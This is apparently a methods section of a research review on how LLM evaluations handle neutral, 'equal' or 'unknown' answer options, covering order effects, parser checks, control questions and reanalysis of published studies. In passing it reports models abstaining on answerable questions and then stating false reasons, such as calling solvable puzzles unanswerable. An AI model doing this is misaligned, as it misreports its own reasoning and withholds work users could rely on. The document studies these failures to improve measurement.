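This rule treats an order effect as a tie, because it counts a model that always picks the item listed first as indifferent. It also lets a report of indifference in one order override a definite choice in the other. If both answers are invalid, the pair stays unranked, like a real gap, even if the cause was only a formatting error. Researchers can undo all of this later if they keep the separate results for each order.

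### Free text sorted by a judge model

The researcher can also drop the list of options, let the model write freely, and have a second model sort the replies. Röttger and colleagues did this with prompts such as one asking for a blog post about a proposition. On about a third of the 62 propositions (19 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral 7B), the model mostly agreed in multiple-choice form but mostly disagreed in free text. No proposition went from disagreement to agreement. The free-text prompts still required a clear stance, so this result shows the effect of the format, not of permission to stay neutral.

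The later *IssueBench* (2025) sorts what models write on 212 political issues by stance, with neutrality as one of the categories. On 180 of the issues, most of GPT-4o-mini's texts took the same stance. For 69 of those, generally politically contested issues, that stance was neutral or ambivalent.

Free text also allows answers that a fixed list can miss. *D2VBench* (2026) had judge models match free-text replies about everyday dilemmas to a fixed set of actions, and its researchers read 100 replies that matched none. In 62, the model passed the decision to an institution, for example by suggesting a call to the police. The other 38 offered moral advice too general to act on. None of these replies expressed indifference, but a judge with a single "neither" category would group them with replies that did.

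The judge should therefore decide separately whether each reply contains a disclaimer, whether it favors one item, and whether it calls the items equal, names a missing detail, or proposes something else. Röttger and colleagues' two annotators agreed perfectly on whether a reply disclaimed opinions. When they had to choose between "both sides", "one side", "refusal" and "none of these", they disagreed on 18 of 100 replies, and 10 of those disagreements were about refusal. Refusal needs a written definition with examples before anyone starts sorting replies.

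### Rotating the positions

The position of a neutral option in the list affects how often a model chooses it. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model*, Han (2026) tested a model based on Qwen3.8-27B with 1,402 questions about social groups. The text did not contain the answers, so "unknown" was correct. Han asked each question three times, with "unknown" in a different position each time. The model chose it 92.58% of the time when it came first, 95.36% when it came second and 95.22% when it came third.

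The averages understate the instability. On 7.8% of the questions, the model switched between abstaining and answering when only the positions of the options changed. On a larger set of questions, with the options shuffled in ten different ways, the same model missed Han's preset pass mark of 93% eight times and met it twice. The effect may well be larger for preference questions near a tie, because they lack the correct answer that helps keep the model's responses stable here.

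Han used cyclic rotation, which moves each option one place along and the last to the front. With tasks X and Y and a neutral option N, the orders are XYN, YNX and NXY. Each option appears in each position once, but X still comes before Y in two of the three orders. A preference study should add the same three orders with X and Y swapped, which makes all six possible orders. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) tested all six orders of two answers plus "unknown", and found that order could change even the apparent direction of a bias. The eight-option prompt above has eight rotations, so running each with the tasks in both orders gives 16 versions.

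If the letter A is always listed first, a model's preference for the letter can't be distinguished from a preference for the first option. *MillStone* (2025), which tests how models respond to arguments on controversial issues, varies both the order of the two positions and the letter attached to each, so these preferences can be separated.

When the options can be ordered in too many ways to test them all, the researcher can randomize the order for every question and count how often the model picks each position. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) does this with five options. In its escalation scenarios, Claude picked the first option in 22.1% of 29,580 answers, compared with the 20% expected from an unbiased model. With so many answers, even this small excess is highly statistically significant, so the size of the deviation is more informative than the test result.

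### Checking the parser and the judge by hand

Han read raw replies and found two faults in his parser, the program that turns a reply into a recorded answer. It had counted unclear replies, such as "AB" or a lone full stop, as the first option. It had also excluded 146 replies that did name an option, out of 416 exclusions in total, because it missed letters with Korean text attached directly to them. He could not count how many unclear replies had been recorded as the first option, because he had stored the raw text only for excluded replies.

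A hand check needs enough examples of the rare categories. Röttger and colleagues compared their judge, a version of GPT-4, with human labels on 200 replies, and it was right on all but one. But only 10 of the 200 were neither agreement nor disagreement. Even if the judge labelled all 10 correctly, its true error rate on such replies could be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. With 100 examples and no errors, the limit falls to 3%. A better sample has an equal number of replies from every category the judge assigned, including "A" and "B", since the judge may have put some neutral replies there. Two people should label the sample without seeing the judge's answers.

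The check also has to cover each model separately, because a judge that works well on long, formal replies may fail on short ones, and that gap in accuracy would look like a difference between the models. Han wrote two programs to detect required warnings in financial advice, one stricter than the other. Of the cases the looser program flagged, the stricter one also flagged 44% for one version of the model and 99% for another.

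Finally, models that refuse often should stay in the results, because refusals are part of what a study of neutral answers is meant to measure. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) excluded four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, for excessive refusals, unstable answers or order effects. That may be sensible when the aim is to place models on a political scale.

### Checklist

- Read some unforced replies from each model before writing the options.
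- Say in the prompt whether "prefer" refers to choices or to feelings, and what happens if the model picks neither item.
- Give ties, gaps, missing details, uncertainty, refusals and disclaimers separate answers, or ask for the reason in a second step.
- Write at least two wordings of every neutral option.
- Compare neutrality rates only between prompts with the same number of options, and state the rate that random picking would give.
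- On a scale, keep refusals out of the midpoint.
- Put every option in every place, and each item before the other equally often.
- Save every raw reply, including those the parser accepted.
- Have two people label a sample from each category for each model, and publish the judge's error rate for neutral replies on its own.
- Fix any pass mark in advance, and report how many arrangements of the options meet it.

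## Control questions that show whether the option is used properly

Before asking about preferences, a researcher can ask control questions, on which a neutral answer is clearly right or clearly wrong. These help show why a model takes a neutral option, which careful wording alone doesn't. A model that answers "equal" on 40% of preference pairs may be undecided about those pairs, or it may answer "equal" on 40% of any questions it is asked.

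### Two error rates

The false neutral rate, f, is how often the model takes a neutral option on questions that have a definite answer. The missed neutral rate, m, is how often it picks an item on questions whose right answer is neutral.

Suppose both rates are the same on the preference questions as on the controls. The observed neutrality rate n then mixes correct neutral answers with false ones. If t is the share of pairs on which a neutral answer is right,

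n = t(1 − m) + (1 − t)f, which gives t = (n − f) / (1 − f − m)

Here are three invented models with the same neutrality rate:

| Model | False neutral rate | Missed neutral rate | Neutrality rate on preference pairs | Estimated share where neutral is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 2% | 5% | 40% | 41% |
| Q | 38% | 5% | 40% | 4% |
| R | 2% | 55% | 40% | 88% |

Model Q chooses the neutral option about as often on questions with obvious answers as on preference pairs, so its 40% rate on the pairs is almost no evidence of how undecided it is. Model R rarely chooses the option when it shouldn't but often fails to choose it when it should, so its 40% rate is far too low as a measure of its indecision.

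The estimate is reliable only if its assumption holds, and real preference pairs are usually closer than obvious controls. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), models compared pairs of text passages, one more relevant to a search than the other, and called a tie on about 24% to 45% of them. They called ties more often when the difference in relevance was smaller. When they did pick a passage, they seldom picked the worse one. The controls should therefore include differences of several sizes, so that the researcher can see how fast the false neutral rate rises as the options get closer.

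Comparing a model's neutrality rate with people's is a weaker check. In *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026), 14% to 18% of the 13,952 comparisons between arguments in a reference set are ties, depending on the aspect of quality, while Mistral-7B called a tie on up to 92%. That gap strongly suggests that Mistral-7B overuses ties, but it doesn't show which ties were wrong.

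### Small models and known ties

Chen and Li (2026), in *Do Evidence-Reading Diagnostics Improve Interface Selection in Small LLM Recommenders?*, measured both error rates on six models with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The models were given the number of users who supported each of two items and had to name the one with more support or declare a tie. There were 54 ties and 204 pairs with a clear winner.

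| Model | False neutral rate | Missed neutral rate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 4B | 1.5% | 100% | 101.5% |
| Phi-4 mini | 80.4% | 18.5% | 98.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 74.5% | 25.9% | 100.4% |

Gemma never found a tie, and Phi found most of them. But if a model ignored the numbers and declared a tie at some fixed rate, the share of ties it missed and the share of non-ties it called ties would add up to 100%. By that measure, Phi's tie answers were no more informative than Gemma's failure to find any, and none of the other three models did better. An inability to read the counts does not fully explain these results. When Chen and Li asked which item had the most support in longer lists with a single winner, Gemma was right 83% of the time and Phi 79%.

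For Qwen3 4B, at least, repeatedly answering "A" was mostly a position bias rather than a way to express indifference. The model chose the first item on 53 of the 54 ties, but also on 88 of the 98 pairs in which the second item had more support.

### An "Unknown" option on questions that have an answer

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, tested the false neutral rate on larger commercial models. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic puzzles whose answer was "true" or "false", then added "Unknown" as a third option. The models chose it on 34.5% of the puzzles, and accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points. Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice questions with four ordinary answers had little effect, with abstention rates between 0.2% and 7.4%. A preference pair with an option to decline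 resembles the true-or-false format, so its control questions should also have two definite answers.

When Ling and colleagues replaced the option "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean", the rate at which models chose it changed by only 6.2 points at most. One model wrote that it would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. A researcher can run the same test by replacing "equal" with a nonsense word on some preference pairs. If the model chooses the nonsense word just as often, its "equal" answers can't be read as judgments of equality.

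With "Unknown" removed, the models correctly answered about 66% of the puzzles they had abandoned, where guessing would give 50%. If a model can solve a share k of these puzzles and guesses on the rest, then k + (1 − k)/2 = 0.66, so k is about a third. On this simple estimate, the models could have solved about a third of the puzzles they abandoned, and the other abstentions may have reflected real uncertainty. The models also chose "Unknown" far more often on puzzles where it was correct, so they weren't choosing it blindly.

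Asking a model why it abstained didn't produce a reliable explanation. In 94.6% to 100% of cases, the three models' stated reason was that the puzzle was unanswerable, though every puzzle had an answer.

### Preferences that a description leaves open

Identical options test whether a model recognizes a tie. Incomparability is harder to test, because nobody knows which options are incomparable for the model itself. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, avoid this problem by describing an imaginary agent's preferences and asking models what follows from them. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

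Suppose someone ranks four dishes in the order curry, pasta, soup, salad. They should prefer curry and soup to pasta and salad, because they rank curry above pasta and soup above salad. But the ranking doesn't settle whether they prefer curry and salad to pasta and soup. Someone who cares most about getting the best dish would choose curry and salad, while someone who cares most about avoiding the worst would choose pasta and soup.

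When the ranking settled the comparison between bundles, the models were always right in 11 of 12 combinations of model and ranking type, and 85% of the time in the other. When the ranking left the comparison open, accuracy never exceeded 20%. The models nearly always applied a lexicographic rule, which favors the bundle containing the highest-ranked item. They kept to it even when the favored bundle held one item and the other held 20. Depending on the model, 70% to 100% of answers didn't mention that this was an assumption. When Hosseini and colleagues rescored the answers to give credit for any stated assumption, the best model still reached only 23%.

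A silent rule like this complicates preference research because it produces the same answer every time, which looks like a firm and consistent preference.

Models identified some gaps more often than others. GPT-5.2 identified none of 60 open bundle comparisons as open in one test, but it identified the gap about half the time when the question concerned an item that the agent had never ranked.

The format of the question also mattered. The basic prompt asked for an answer in free text, a second version added "if known", and a third offered multiple-choice answers that included not having enough information. Both additions helped on some tasks, and multiple choice helped most. Its cost shows up in another task, where the models read 150 statements of the form "x is preferred to y" about 100 items and had to compare two of them. The answer was definite if a chain of statements connected the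 two items, and open if none did. The table gives the share of correct answers:

| Model | Open, free text | Open, multiple choice | Definite, free text | Definite, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

All four models scored perfectly on the open questions under multiple choice, so the definite questions were needed to show that only Gemini could tell the two kinds apart. GPT-5.2 and OSS-120B had often given up the search too early and declared the items incomparable, which was correct whenever no chain existed.

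Warning the model had a similar drawback. On the bundle questions, a general warning that the preferences might not determine the answer raised GPT-5.2's accuracy on open cases from 0% to 80%, but lowered it on definite cases from 100% to 43%. Worked examples helped some models, but only with the kind of gap they illustrated. On questions about unranked items, examples about unranked items raised Claude's accuracy from 0% to 97%, while examples about bundles left it at 0%. A set of control questions should therefore include several kinds of gap.

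Hosseini and colleagues also gave the models lists of proposed trades or matches and asked which one met a stated condition, such as leaving no two participants who would both agree to switch to each other. In some cases no proposal could meet the condition, so "none of the above" was correct. GPT-5.2 chose that answer in 61% of these cases, Gemini in 59%, OSS-120B in 56% and Claude in 3%. No model chose it when a valid solution existed. The false neutral rate was therefore zero, and the missed neutral rate ranged from 39% to 97%.

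When the models had to construct a solution themselves, they could make the opposite error. On the largest version of one matching problem, OSS-120B correctly reported that no solution existed in 97% of infeasible cases, but it never produced a valid matching in the feasible ones. Error rates from one format may not hold in another, so the controls need to use the same format as the preference questions.

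All these tasks test reasoning about preferences that the prompt describes, not the model's own. A model could pass them and still answer "equal" out of habit when asked about its own choices. It could also fail them because the logic is hard. The tasks are useful for checking whether a model can recognize that a question about preferences has no definite answer.

### Option capture

A model with option capture abstains whenever it is offered the option, even when a definite answer is correct. Rath (2026), in *What the Abstention Option Measures*, studied this in models of 135 million to 3.8 billion parameters made by distillation, which trains a small model on a larger one's outputs. Developers often judge the fairness of such models with questions like those Han used, where "unknown" can be the right answer. Distillation can make a model lose some of its correct refusals, and an obvious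 remedy is to add examples of refusal to the training data.

Rath tried this on SmolLM2-1.7B, a small open model, with refusals making up 1% to 7% of the training data. He tested the trained versions on 2,376 school science questions, each with four answers, one of them correct. Most versions were about as accurate as the original model. But when he added a fifth option, "Cannot be determined", the four versions trained on plain letter refusals chose it for 63%, 85%, 85% and 95% of the questions, compared with 14% for the original model. The same training looked like a success on the fairness questions, because always answering "unknown" avoids stereotypes.

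Capture can also exist before any such training. A model with 360 million parameters that hadn't had this training took the option on 93% of questions in a harder science test. Rath's criterion, which he fixed in advance, counts a model as captured if it takes the option at least 5 percentage points more often than its own starting version on two or more benchmarks. This works for measuring the effect of training, but it can't detect capture that was already present in the starting version. A preference study therefore also needs an absolute limit on how often a model takes the option.

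Control questions can miss a model's habit of choosing the extra option if that option has an unfamiliar letter. On a third benchmark, the extra option was sixth in the list, and most versions of SmolLM2-1.7B almost never chose it, apparently because its letter had not appeared in their training. Control questions should use the same letters and number of options as the main questions.

These models are far smaller than the ones in most preference studies. Ling and colleagues found that Google's smaller Gemma 4 models abstained more after instruction training, but that this increase largely disappeared at 26 and 31 billion parameters. Rath's percentages therefore don't predict how a large model would do on the test, but running it on one takes only a few hundred ordinary questions.

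### The resampling floor

Researchers often want to know whether a new prompt or a round of training changed a model's neutral answers. Some answers will change anyway, because sampling is random. The resampling floor measures how many. To compute it:

1. Ask the unchanged model every question once and mark the neutral answers.
2. Ask the same model the same questions again, with the same prompt and temperature but a new random seed.
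3. Of the questions marked in the first run, find the share on which the model now picks an item. Averaged over several pairs of runs, this share is the floor.
4. Make the change under study, ask again, and compute the same share against the original answers.
5. Subtract the floor. What is left is the excess that the change may explain.

Suppose a model answers "equal" on 80 of 200 pairs. On a second run with the same prompt, 20 of those 80 become choices, so the floor is 25%. With new wording, 28 of the 80 become choices, or 35%. The new wording accounts for about 10 percentage points of that 35%.

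Rath counted refusals that turned into stereotyped answers but not those that turned into the opposite answer. Even so, in the models that refused unreliably, resampling alone turned between 10% and 27% of refusals into stereotyped answers. One round of fine-tuning seemed to do this to 38% of refusals in the 1-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, but resampling alone accounted for 27 of those 38 percentage points. In Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3.5-mini, which refused reliably, the rate from resampling alone was below 1%.

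The floor also shows whether neutral answers belong to particular pairs. If a model takes the neutral option on pair i with probability pᵢ, the expected floor is

Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / Σ pᵢ

Suppose two models are each neutral half the time. One gives a neutral answer with probability 0.5 on every pair, so its floor is 50%. The other is always neutral on half the pairs and never on the rest, so its floor is zero. Only the second model distinguishes between pairs. In general, a floor close to 1 − n means that the model gives neutral answers almost at random.

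A result below the floor doesn't prove that a change left the neutral answers intact, because the model may be refusing more often. One distilled version of SmolLM2-1.7B converted only 1.2% of the original refusals into stereotypes, against a floor of 10.1%, because it had begun refusing 59% of questions, up from 5%. Reports therefore need to give the overall neutrality rate alongside the excess over the floor.

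A model can give the same answer every time and still be wrong. Ling and colleagues reran the puzzles on which a model had abstained, and it answered "Unknown" in all three repeats for 66.1% of them, although the correct answer was always either true or false.

Survey researchers also repeat questions when studying people, but they don't treat every changed answer as a mistake. *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products* notes that an inconsistent answer to a repeated choice doesn't violate random utility theory, in which values vary from moment to moment. In *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, 57.9% of choices were the same the second time, compared with about 45% expected by chance if the two main alternatives were equally popular. Few respondents opted out both times.

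### Parser errors that look like choices

Rath also found a parser fault like the one that led Won and colleagues to count refusals as choices. When a reply has no clear answer, a common fallback is to take the first "A", "B" or "C" anywhere in it. In the worst case, this rule would have contaminated 91% of a model's parsed answers, recording nearly all of them as "A".

Rath's corrected parser looks for a letter on its own, then a letter at the start, then a phrase such as "the answer is B", and finally text that matches exactly one option. He excluded any model if the parser could read fewer than half of its replies. The control questions help to catch parsing errors, because when a model seems to choose A on every identical pair, the parser may have recorded choices the model never made.

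### A usable control set

| Control | Example | Right answer | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious fact | Which number is larger, 7 or 4? | 7 | Option capture |
| Obvious preference | A pair on which the model chose the same item every time in the baseline, in both orders | That item | False neutral rate on preferences |
| Identical options | The same task listed twice | "Equal" | Missed ties and position bias |
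| Undetermined case | Ann prefers tea to coffee and juice to water. Does she prefer tea or juice? | "Cannot tell" | Missed gaps in information |
| Its determined twin | The same, but Ann also prefers coffee to juice | Tea | False neutral rate on questions of that form |
| Repeat | Any preference pair, asked again with a new seed | No fixed answer | Resampling floor |

A model that abstains on both obvious factual questions and obvious preference pairs probably has option capture. If it answers the factual questions but says it has no preferences on every obvious preference pair, a disclaimer learned in training is the more likely cause. In that case, its neutral answers aren't clearly errors, because the disclaimer may refer to feelings.

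When a control question offers two identical options, the instructions should tell the model to answer "equal" whenever neither option is better. Without that instruction, picking one isn't a mistake, because an indifferent agent loses nothing by choosing at random. Some pairs should be paraphrases of the same task, because a model can spot an exact copy without comparing the tasks.

The researcher should mix the controls in with the preference questions and use the same settings for both. A hundred questions of each kind give only a rough estimate of the error rate. With 5 errors in 100, the true rate could be from about 2% to 11%. With 20 errors in 400, the range narrows to about 3% to 8%.

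### When to stop

The researcher should fix the limits before seeing the preference data. Apart from the parsing rule, which is Rath's, the following are rules of thumb. Any one of these results should stop a study from reading a model's neutral answers as indecision:

- The parser can't read at least half of the replies.
- The model takes a neutral option on more than 10% of the obvious facts.
- The neutrality rate on preference pairs is not clearly higher than on obvious preferences.
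- The two error rates add up to more than 50%. At a sum of 80%, an error of 2 points in the neutrality rate shifts the estimate of t by 10 points.
- The resampling floor is close to 1 − n.

A high missed neutral rate is less damaging by itself. If the model almost never wrongly chooses the neutral option, its neutral answers are still informative, and the neutrality rate can serve as a lower bound.

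If a model fails the control questions, the researcher can still report the forced-choice results, or rewrite the options and try again. The second attempt needs new control questions, because adjusting the prompt until the model passes the old ones makes the error rates look lower than they are.

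## How often models take the neutral options, and how results change

Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, offered neutral options to 24 language models to see how this would affect an earlier finding from forced choices, that the values models state are a poor guide to the choices they make. Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, had ranked values by what models stated and by what they chose. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.115 for GPT-4o and −0.318 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

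### Sixteen values, asked about in two ways

Chiu and colleagues drew 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity, from principles published by Anthropic and OpenAI. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write dilemmas in which an AI system must choose between two actions. For example, it might report a lie, which supports truthfulness, or let the lie stand to save a life, which supports protection and care. A language model labeled the values behind each action, and people checked the labels.

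Mahajan and colleagues measured stated preferences by asking which of two values should generally take priority when they conflict, without describing a situation. They asked about each pair of values in five wordings and both orders, for a total of 1,200 questions. For revealed preferences, in the looser sense that includes hypothetical choices, they used 3,000 of the dilemmas. In both parts, models could also call the two options equal, or say that it depended or that they could not decide. The researchers ran every model at temperature 0, had GPT-4o-mini sort the replies, and left neutral answers out of the rankings.

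The stated ranking uses each value's win rate, which is the share of its definite comparisons in which the model picks it. If a model chooses between privacy and another value 80 times and picks privacy 60 times, privacy's win rate is 75%.

The revealed ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess. When a model picks an action, the values behind it win and the values behind the other action lose. Winners gain points and losers give them up, and an unexpected win is worth more. The expected score of value x against value y is

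E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(y) − R(x))/400))

where R is the current rating. With a common chess setting of 32 points at stake, beating an equally rated opponent earns 16 points, and beating one rated 200 points higher earns 24. Unlike a win rate, an Elo rating therefore takes the strength of the opponents into account.

Spearman's correlation, ρ, then compares the two rankings. If d is the difference between a value's two ranks, then for 16 values without ties

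ρ = 1 − Σd²/680

Identical rankings have a correlation of 1, reversed rankings −1, and unrelated rankings about 0. At a correlation of 0.7, a value's two ranks typically differ by 3.6 places, and at 0.2 they differ by 5.8. With only 16 values, two random rankings have a correlation above 0.5 or below −0.5 about 5% of the time, so the negative figures for GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are compatible with no relationship.

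### How often the models were neutral

On the abstract questions, neutrality rates ran from 48.2% to 100%. Two of the four options were neutral, so a model picking at random would have been neutral 50% of the time, and even the most decisive model was neutral about that often. This may be largely because the questions don't describe a situation, and whether privacy should outrank truthfulness, for example, depends on the situation. Some models, such as Qwen-3-8B, mostly answered "depends".

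The dilemmas supply a situation, but many models still didn't choose. The differences between model families were large:

- Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 models mostly picked one of the two actions.
- Variants of Mistral-3-8B gave neutral answers to nearly all the dilemmas.
- Gemma-3-4B answered "equal" in about 70% of cases.

Mahajan and colleagues give most of the other rates only in a chart. They report no control questions, so it is unclear how much of this neutrality is indecision and how much is a habit of choosing neutral options. The neutral options were also always listed third and fourth.

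When a dilemma adds only "equal" and "depends" to its two actions, models may sometimes answer "depends" because they would choose an action that isn't listed. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) gave fifteen models a compromise and a reframed alternative alongside the two original actions. Most of the models, like the human participants, picked the compromise most often.

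### Three combinations of forced and neutral answers

Mahajan and colleagues compared the stated and revealed rankings under three conditions. They also checked whether the two rankings matched more closely in more capable models, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had scores for 16 of the models.

| Neutral options offered | Correlation between stated and revealed rankings | Its correlation with capability |
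|---|---|---|
| In neither part | Varies widely between models | −0.20 (p = 0.47) |
| For stated preferences only | Rises markedly; Llama 3.1 405B goes from about 0.2 to about 0.7 | 0.58 (p = 0.02) |
| In both parts | Near zero or negative for many models | −0.04 (p = 0.88) |

The p-value is the probability of a correlation at least this strong if there were no relationship. The evidence for a link with capability in the second condition is weak. Mahajan and colleagues also calculated Pearson's correlation, which measures straight-line relationships, and got 0.42 with a p-value of 0.11. Of the six tests they ran, only one gave a p-value below the usual threshold of 0.05.

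They conclude that neutral options filter out weak preferences. On this reading, forcing a model to choose between two values it hardly distinguishes adds noise to its stated ranking, and removing that noise leaves the strong priorities that also guide the model's choices. In the third condition, so many dilemma answers are neutral that the rest no longer produce a stable ranking.

### Do the neutral answers mark weak preferences?

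The published results don't establish that neutral options act as a filter, though this is plausible. Dropping neutral answers changes which comparisons go into the ranking, which can reorder the values even if no preference changes.

Suppose that a model ranks truthfulness above privacy, privacy above care, and care above creativity. With neutral options available, it makes a definite choice only between truthfulness and privacy, and between care and creativity:

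| Value | Win rate, all six pairs forced | Win rate, two retained pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | 100% | 100% |
| Privacy | 67% | 0% |
| Care | 33% | 100% |
| Creativity | 0% | 0% |

Care now ranks above privacy, although the model would pick privacy over care if forced to choose. Privacy lost its only remaining comparison because that comparison was with the strongest value. A method that adjusts for the strength of opponents, such as Elo, would help only if chains of comparisons connected all the values.

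The rankings also rest on less data. With 1,200 forced answers, each value appears in 150 comparisons. About 78 of those remain at the lowest neutrality rate, 48.2%, but only 7 or 8 remain at 95% and one or two at 99%. Because models choose neutral options on different questions, a difference between two models may come from which questions each one answered. This could also explain the link with capability.

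A change of wording may also have contributed to the closer match. Mahajan and colleagues describe the fully forced condition as a reproduction of Chiu and colleagues' method, which used questions such as "Which is more important to uphold". Mahajan and colleagues' own questions ask which value should take priority in a conflict, and the dilemmas present such conflicts. If the forced condition kept the older wording, the match could be closer partly because the new questions are more similar to the dilemmas.

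A control analysis could separate these explanations:

1. Collect forced answers with the same wording as the questions that offer neutral options.
2. Rank the values using only the forced answers to comparisons on which the model made a definite choice when it could have been neutral.
3. Rank them again using forced answers to an equal number of randomly chosen comparisons, with each value appearing as often as in step 2. Repeat this many times.
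4. Correlate every ranking with the same forced-choice dilemma results.

If the retained comparisons match the dilemmas clearly better than the random ones do, the neutral answers were removing the less informative comparisons. If the two subsets match equally well, but the answers given when neutral options were available match better than both, offering those options changed what the model chose. Mahajan and colleagues have published their models' answers, so part of this analysis may need no new queries.

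Forced answers also provide a more direct way to check whether neutral answers mark weak preferences. If a preference is weak, the forced answer should change when the wording or the order changes. If a model picks truthfulness over creativity in all ten versions of a forced question but answers "it depends" when it can, the neutral answer does not mark a weak preference. Researchers should therefore compare the consistency of forced answers on the dropped pairs with their consistency on the retained ones.

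The third condition also raises a problem for the filter reading. If dropping weak comparisons makes the stated ranking clearer, dropping undecided dilemmas should do the same for the revealed ranking, at least while enough dilemmas remain. One possible reason it doesn't is that dilemmas compare values much less directly. An abstract question compares two values, whereas a dilemma can involve several on each side, so it takes many more choices to rank them. A model that is neutral on 99% of 3,000 dilemmas leaves only 30 choices. The near-zero correlations are therefore no evidence that models act against their stated values. Llama models would be the best test, because they kept most of their choices. If their correlations also fell to near zero, lack of data could not be the whole explanation.

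Mahajan and colleagues also put each model's stated ranking, from the questions with neutral options, into its system prompt and told it to follow that order in the dilemmas. This should have been easy if the ranking captured the model's real priorities, but the match between the ranking and the model's choices often got worse, and it did so consistently for Claude models. The length of the list, 16 values, may be part of the reason, since Mahajan and colleagues cite earlier work in which such prompts helped much more with three values than with six.

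### A study in which the neutral option seemed to matter less

In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, a study of social bias, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) reached a different conclusion about neutral options. They tested 19 open-weight models, ten of them in the main analysis, on questions that don't give enough information to determine a correct answer. One question mentions only that a man and a woman were late for a meeting, then asks who the secretary was. The models reasoned step by step and answered each question 25 times in each order. In a second run, the researchers added "Prefer not to answer", always as the last option.

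They measure bias by the parity gap, the difference between the shares of definite answers that favor each group. If 75% favor men and 25% favor women, the gap is 50 points. Their text describes the effect of the neutral option as marginal, with shifts of more than 5 points being rare. Their results table does not support this. For gender, 23 of the 50 combinations of model and benchmark shifted by at least 5 points, and they follow a pattern:

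| Question (benchmark) | Neutrality rate, ten main models | Gaps that shifted by 5 points or more |
|---|---|---|
| Which sentence is odder? (StereoSet) | 0.4–19.6% | 1 of 10, an increase |
| Which sentence is odder? (RedditBias) | 0.5–43.6% | 4 of 10, all increases |
| Who probably wrote this toxic text? (DecodingTrust-Toxicity) | 0–84.0% | 3 of 10, all increases |
| Who should receive this benefit? (DiscrimEvalGen) | 38.4–98.0% | 6 of 10, four of them decreases |
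| Who was the secretary? (BBQ) | 80.5–99.7% | 9 of 10, all decreases |

On the three benchmarks where models usually still chose a side, every large shift made the remaining answers more one-sided. This is expected if models take the neutral option when their preferences are weak and choose a side when they are strong. On the two benchmarks where most models were nearly always neutral, most of the large shifts made the remaining answers less one-sided.

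The scoring rule can explain at least some of the decreases. If all 25 answers to a question in one order are neutral, Marcuzzi and colleagues score that set as an even split, which pulls the average gap toward zero. Qwen3.5-27B was neutral on 98.6% of its answers to the secretary questions. If every answer had that same chance of being neutral, about 70% of the sets of 25 would be entirely neutral. The gap would then fall from 10.4 points to about 3.1 with no change in the underlying preference, close to the reported 3.0. This calculation fits the other models less closely, perhaps because their neutral answers are concentrated on particular questions.

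So the two studies are compatible. When a model takes the neutral option only sometimes, its remaining answers lean the same way as before, slightly more strongly. When it takes the option nearly always, the result depends on the few remaining answers and the scoring rule. The parity gap can also still be measured when many answers are missing, because it is one average over many questions about the same two groups, while a ranking of 16 values needs enough comparisons for every value.

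The rates depend heavily on the question. Llama 4 Scout chose neutral options least often of the ten main models on all five benchmarks, in line with what Mahajan and colleagues found for Llama models, but its rate ranged from 0% to 80.5%. A reasoning version of Ministral 3 8B, from the family that hardly ever chose in the dilemmas, was neutral on 0.6% of the StereoSet questions and 88.1% of the secretary questions. Asking about one person at a time also lowered most rates. When asked whether the woman was the secretary, with the options "Yes", "No" and "Skip", the ten main models skipped 15.6% to 47.2% of the time.

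### Does abstaining more mean being less biased?

Some researchers treat a high neutrality rate as a sign of fairness. Marcuzzi and colleagues argue against this, partly because their ranking of models by abstention bore no significant relation to their ranking by parity gap on the secretary and benefit questions. (On the other three benchmarks there was a moderate relationship.)

For the secretary questions, their figures for individual models don't fit that result. The six models that abstained least, on 70% to 88% of questions, had the six largest gaps, from 21 to 37 points. The other 13 had gaps of 15 points or less. The scoring rule would produce this pattern by itself, so the pattern isn't good evidence that models that abstain more are fairer either.

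Qwen2.5-14B preferred not to answer 75.6% of the toxic-text questions, but when it did answer, it nearly always blamed the same gender. The gap between genders was 94.6 points, up from 69 without the neutral option. Reporting only the neutrality rate would have hidden this increase.

Models can also sound neutral while favoring one group. Marcuzzi and colleagues searched the models' reasoning for words such as "random", "unsure" and "equally", then checked whether the model picked the same group after they swapped the options. Random picks would match half the time, but Qwen3.5-27B's picks matched 90.6% of the time on RedditBias. Because keyword matching is crude, they also told the models to answer at random. This nearly removed the gap for some models on some benchmarks, but Llama 3.1 70B still had a gap of 92.3 points on the toxic-text questions.

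Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, found a similar mismatch when models played the part of a user. The prompt described the user as either risk-seeking or risk-averse, and stated that the user had no preference about color. A neutral user's choice of phone case shouldn't change with their attitude to risk, though they don't have to pick each color half the time. On tests of this kind with five open-weight models, the choice shifted noticeably in 37.7% to 76.3% of 477 scenarios, depending on the model. When the prompt gave the user a definite color preference instead, the choice shifted in at most 3.6%. The models often reported the user's neutrality correctly and still made choices that depended on risk.

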